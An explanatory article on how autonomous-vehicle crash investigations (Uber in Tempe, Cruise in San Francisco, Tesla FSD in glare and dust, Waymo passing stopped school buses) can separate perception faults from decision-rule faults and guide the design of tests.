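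The log allows a rough comparison of the two faults. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and limited how quickly it could build up. When the lidar first labelled the woman a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 m away and could have stopped in about 42 m within those limits. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it was about 22 m away, too close to stop. Braking then would have reduced the impact speed from 63 km/h to about 56 km/h within Uber's limits, or to about 28 km/h if the brakes had reached 7 m/s² at once. The wrong prediction was therefore the more important fault, although harder braking might have made the crash survivable.

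A simple test could have exposed the problem. Testers take a recording of an object crossing the road, change its label every half second, and check whether the predicted path still crosses the road. This relation test doesn't require anyone to anticipate a woman pushing a bicycle. More driving on the same road was a poor substitute, since Uber's cars had already covered that route about 50,000 times.

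After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It then simulated the crash with the new version, which recognised the woman 88 m away and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. The result is encouraging, but Uber ran the simulation itself, on a scene its engineers already knew. Volvo simulated the crash with its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. In this simulation, which assumed perfect sensors, the car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three.

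NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, because she kept looking down towards her phone, as the probable cause, and listed Uber's weak safety management as a contributing factor. The probable cause omits the software faults, but NTSB's separate findings cover the software's inability to classify the pedestrian and predict her path. For testers who want to know which step failed, the log is a better starting point than the probable cause.

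### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Exponent found that the robotaxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other car. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* adds that the robotaxi slowed slightly just before hitting her, and that its left wheel ran over her before it stopped.

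Exponent found no way the car could have predicted the accident up to that point. But once the woman was on the ground, the lidar's object detection lost her. A camera on the left side still showed her feet and lower legs, and Electrek's *Here's what happened at Cruise after the pedestrian dragging incident* (2024) reports that the system detected the legs briefly but never classified or tracked them.

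The system also mistook the frontal impact for a side impact, so it pulled over to the kerb instead of staying where it was, and dragged her about 6 m at 12 km/h. According to Fox Business, the car was already in the lane next to the kerb but failed to recognise this, so it had no need to pull over.

The car wrongly classified the collision as a minor side impact and followed its rule for that case, which was to pull over. The rule is sensible because it clears the road. But the system had tracked a pedestrian into the car's path moments earlier, and it should not have treated the road as clear just because it could no longer detect her. A better rule would have kept the car still until the system had established where she was, however it classified the impact.

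Many simulations end at the first collision, so they would miss this fault, which begins at that point. Testers could have continued the simulation with a dummy under the car, or deleted the pedestrian from the object list after impact to see whether the car moved. The side camera also needed a separate test with partly hidden people, because a detector that finds whole pedestrians may not recognise a pair of legs.

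### Tesla in glare and dust

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, detects when its cameras' view has degraded and warns the driver in time. FSD relies only on cameras, and the driver must be ready to take over. Tesla introduced software meant to detect degraded visibility when it began dropping radar in 2021.

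NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) closes the first stage of the inquiry, which ran from October 2024 to March 2026. It lists nine crashes, one fatal, and gives glare and airborne particles as examples of what reduced visibility. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system didn't detect the poor visibility, didn't warn the driver until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

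Tesla reported the fatal November 2023 crash to NHTSA seven months after it happened and began work on an update to the degradation software the next day. By its own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

The inquiry then moved to an engineering analysis, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles according to NHTSA (2026). The Chinese news site iFeng, relaying a report by Electrek, describes this as the last step before NHTSA closes a case or seeks a recall. iFeng's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026) reports that in July the regulator demanded records about an internal Tesla document on radar and asked about a 2024 change that turned the degradation warning from red to yellow and removed its sound. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* described the analysis as still under way in October 2026. NHTSA has raised concerns about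 the software but has not so far concluded that it is defective.

Testers would need to measure when the detector loses the vehicle ahead and when the driver gets a warning, in both artificial and real glare, dust and fog. The pass mark for the warning depends on the stopping distance. At 100 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 90 m to stop, so the warning for a stationary car ahead must come at least 3.2 seconds before impact. A distracted driver would need longer.

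If the cameras can't detect an obstacle in time and the monitor doesn't detect the failure, the decision logic receives no signal to slow the car. Better driving rules would help only if they made the car drive more cautiously based on other evidence, such as the sun's position or a dust forecast.

### Waymo and the stopped school buses

US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing. In autumn 2025, driverless cars from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them. Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the regulator, NHTSA, to recall the software in 3,067 vehicles.

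Waymo had programmed its cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses. An update released in August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. A car waiting for a stopped bus could now classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on to clear the path.

The prediction was wrong, and so was the priority of the rules. Even if the car had been blocking the bus, it should have stayed where it was until the lights stopped flashing. Waymo's fix was to stop the obstruction rule from overriding the school bus rule.

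The substitution experiment described earlier could have found this fault before release. Testers give the decision logic an accurate description of a stopped bus, keep the bus's lights flashing for several minutes, and check that the car doesn't move. They also need to vary the predicted intentions of the bus, because the true object list alone might never trigger the wrong rule. A test that ended as soon as the car stopped would have passed the faulty software. These tests belong in every release, because the obstruction rule existed before the August update and caused this behaviour only after engineers changed another part of the software.

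The first known case occurred on 22 September. Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October, after noticing that its cars were passing buses more often, and the company installed the fix between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations for this behaviour and no collisions.

More incidents followed, and in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the regulator as saying that most of the incidents occurred after the date of the fix. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a Reuters report, cites 19 violations documented by the Austin school district and six by Atlanta's public schools. In one Austin case, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

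Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is limited evidence of improvement, because the first known incident didn't lead to a citation, according to Waymo's own recall report, and schools were closed for part of the period. The number of stopped buses its cars met, and how often the cars remained stopped for them, would be much stronger evidence.

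Another Waymo recall also involved a failure to act on a correct detection. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), cars on higher-speed roads could detect a flooded lane that might be impassable and slow down without stopping. Better flood detection would not have fixed this problem.

### A wrong answer from a remote agent

One incident after the fix was different in that it involved a remote worker's error. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin stopped to pick up students, with its lights flashing and stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote worker a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker, in Michigan, answered no, and the car drove past the bus. This account comes from the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped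 Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which doesn't yet give a cause.

The worker's answer was a data feed because it didn't come from the car's own sensors. It was new, unlike an outdated ship position, but it was wrong, and the car acted on it.

NTSB doesn't say what the worker could see or how long they took to answer. The image may have been poor, or the lights may have been between flashes. NTSB also doesn't explain why the car sent the question. The car's software may have had low confidence in its reading of the signals, in which case a better detector might have made the question unnecessary.

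Testers can show remote workers recorded scenes with known answers, at a realistic pace, and count the mistakes. They can then give the car wrong answers in simulation and see what it does. If workers are wrong in 1 of 200 cases and the car always obeys, it will pass an active school bus about five times in every 1,000 such questions. Waymo could require a second worker to confirm any answer that lets the car pass. If the two workers' mistakes were independent, the rate would fall to about 0.025 per 1,000, but two people looking at the same blurred image would often make the same mistake.

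Five other vehicles passed the same bus, at least four of them in front of the waiting car or alongside it. A system that learns from surrounding traffic could take this as a sign that it was safe to go.

### Wrong picture or wrong rule

The bus incidents look the same to a bystander, but in the first group the car made a bad decision, while in Austin it acted on bad information. To tell these failures apart, investigators can ask what would have happened if one part of the system had been right and the rest had stayed the same. The answers below are inferences from the published accounts, since nobody reran most of these cases with one part replaced.

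| Case | With a correct picture | With a better rule and the same picture |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe | Could have stopped in time | Would have hit her more slowly |
| Cruise, after the first impact | Would probably have stayed still | Would have stayed still if the rule accounted for a lost pedestrian |
| Tesla, poor visibility | Could have braked or warned earlier | Little change, unless the car slowed on other evidence |
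| Waymo, autumn 2025 | Would probably have waited, as earlier software did | Would have waited |
| Waymo, Austin, January 2026 | Would probably have waited | Might have waited for a second answer |

In most rows, more than one repair could have helped. Engineers should usually combine them, because they fail in different circumstances. For example, a tracker that keeps a record of pedestrians after the sensors lose them will sometimes drop one, and a car that stays still after every impact will sometimes block an ambulance.

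The distinction also helps testers choose what to repeat after a fix. Waymo's recall changed the order of two rules, so the obvious check was to test a stopped bus with every kind of predicted intention, but that would not have covered a wrong answer from a remote worker. A team that defines success as "the car doesn't pass stopped school buses" has to test every way the car could decide to pass one.

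### Why accidents make poor statistics

Accidents are a biased sample of errors, because errors that somebody corrects, or that happen on an empty road, mostly stay out of public view. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator in Tempe would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. If the actual operator had braked in time, the tracking fault would still have occurred, but no federal report would have described it.

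Errors are also more likely to become public where cameras record them. The Austin bus carried cameras that record vehicles passing its stop arms, so the school district had evidence of violations. Few other places where a car could break a traffic rule have a camera to record it. Waymo may therefore look worse at handling school buses than at other tasks only because more of its mistakes there are recorded.

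Violations this rare are also hard to find in ordinary driving. In the October 2025 document that opened its school bus investigation, NHTSA said Waymo drove about two million miles a week. The 12 citations in the recall report fall within about seven weeks, or roughly one per 1.2 million miles. At that rate, a fleet that drove 100,000 test miles would have had about a 92% chance of receiving no citations. The true rate of violations was higher, since not every one led to a citation, but engineers would still learn more from a few hundred staged bus stops than from spending the same money on ordinary driving.

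Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling kept it from uniformly identifying all crashes that happened with the system engaged, and the regulator believes this could have led to under-reporting. Even if the count of nine crashes is complete, it isn't enough to calculate a crash rate, because nobody has published how far those millions of cars drove in glare or dust.

The company involved often gives the first account, and sometimes the only one. Fortune (2024) reports that Cruise initially told some regulators that its car had stopped after hitting the woman, without mentioning that it had then dragged her. According to Electrek, more than 100 employees knew the full story before Cruise met officials the next day, but the company relied on a video to show what had happened instead of describing it. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. According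 to Cruise, one reason the state gave was that the company had failed to disclose the dragging.

Cruise then paid for both reviews of the incident. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel, the law firm behind one of them, also had Cruise and General Motors as clients. The technical findings were damaging to Cruise, which makes them more believable, but Exponent's report was redacted before publication. Even outside analyses such as Koopman (2024) have to rely mainly on these two documents. The explanation of Waymo's rule conflict likewise comes from Waymo, whose engineers had logs that outsiders lacked.

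Redaction can hide the details that testers need. OhMyGeek!'s *Tesla confirma que Autopilot estaba activado en dos choques fatales* (2026) describes two fatal crashes in October 2025 in which trucks hit Teslas that had stopped on motorways. Tesla reported that driver assistance was engaged but withheld the narrative and the software version. The cars may have braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, or the drivers may have fallen ill or asleep. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a later fatal crash in New Jersey, for which Tesla again confirmed that driver assistance was engaged but redacted its account.

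Good investigations also take time. NTSB published its Tempe report 20 months after the crash, and Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the final report on those incidents to take 12 to 24 months. By then the software on the road will have changed many times. Teams can still use the findings if they turn each accident into a permanent test and vary the speed, light and position, so that engineers can't pass by fixing only the original scene.

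To determine whether a car perceived its environment correctly, investigators need a record of what it perceived. In the Tempe crash, the radar detected the woman more than three seconds before she appeared on the dashcam video, which shows her only about two seconds before impact. Investigators who visited the site at the same hour also found that visibility was considerably better than it appears in the video. The video alone could suggest that nobody could have seen her sooner.
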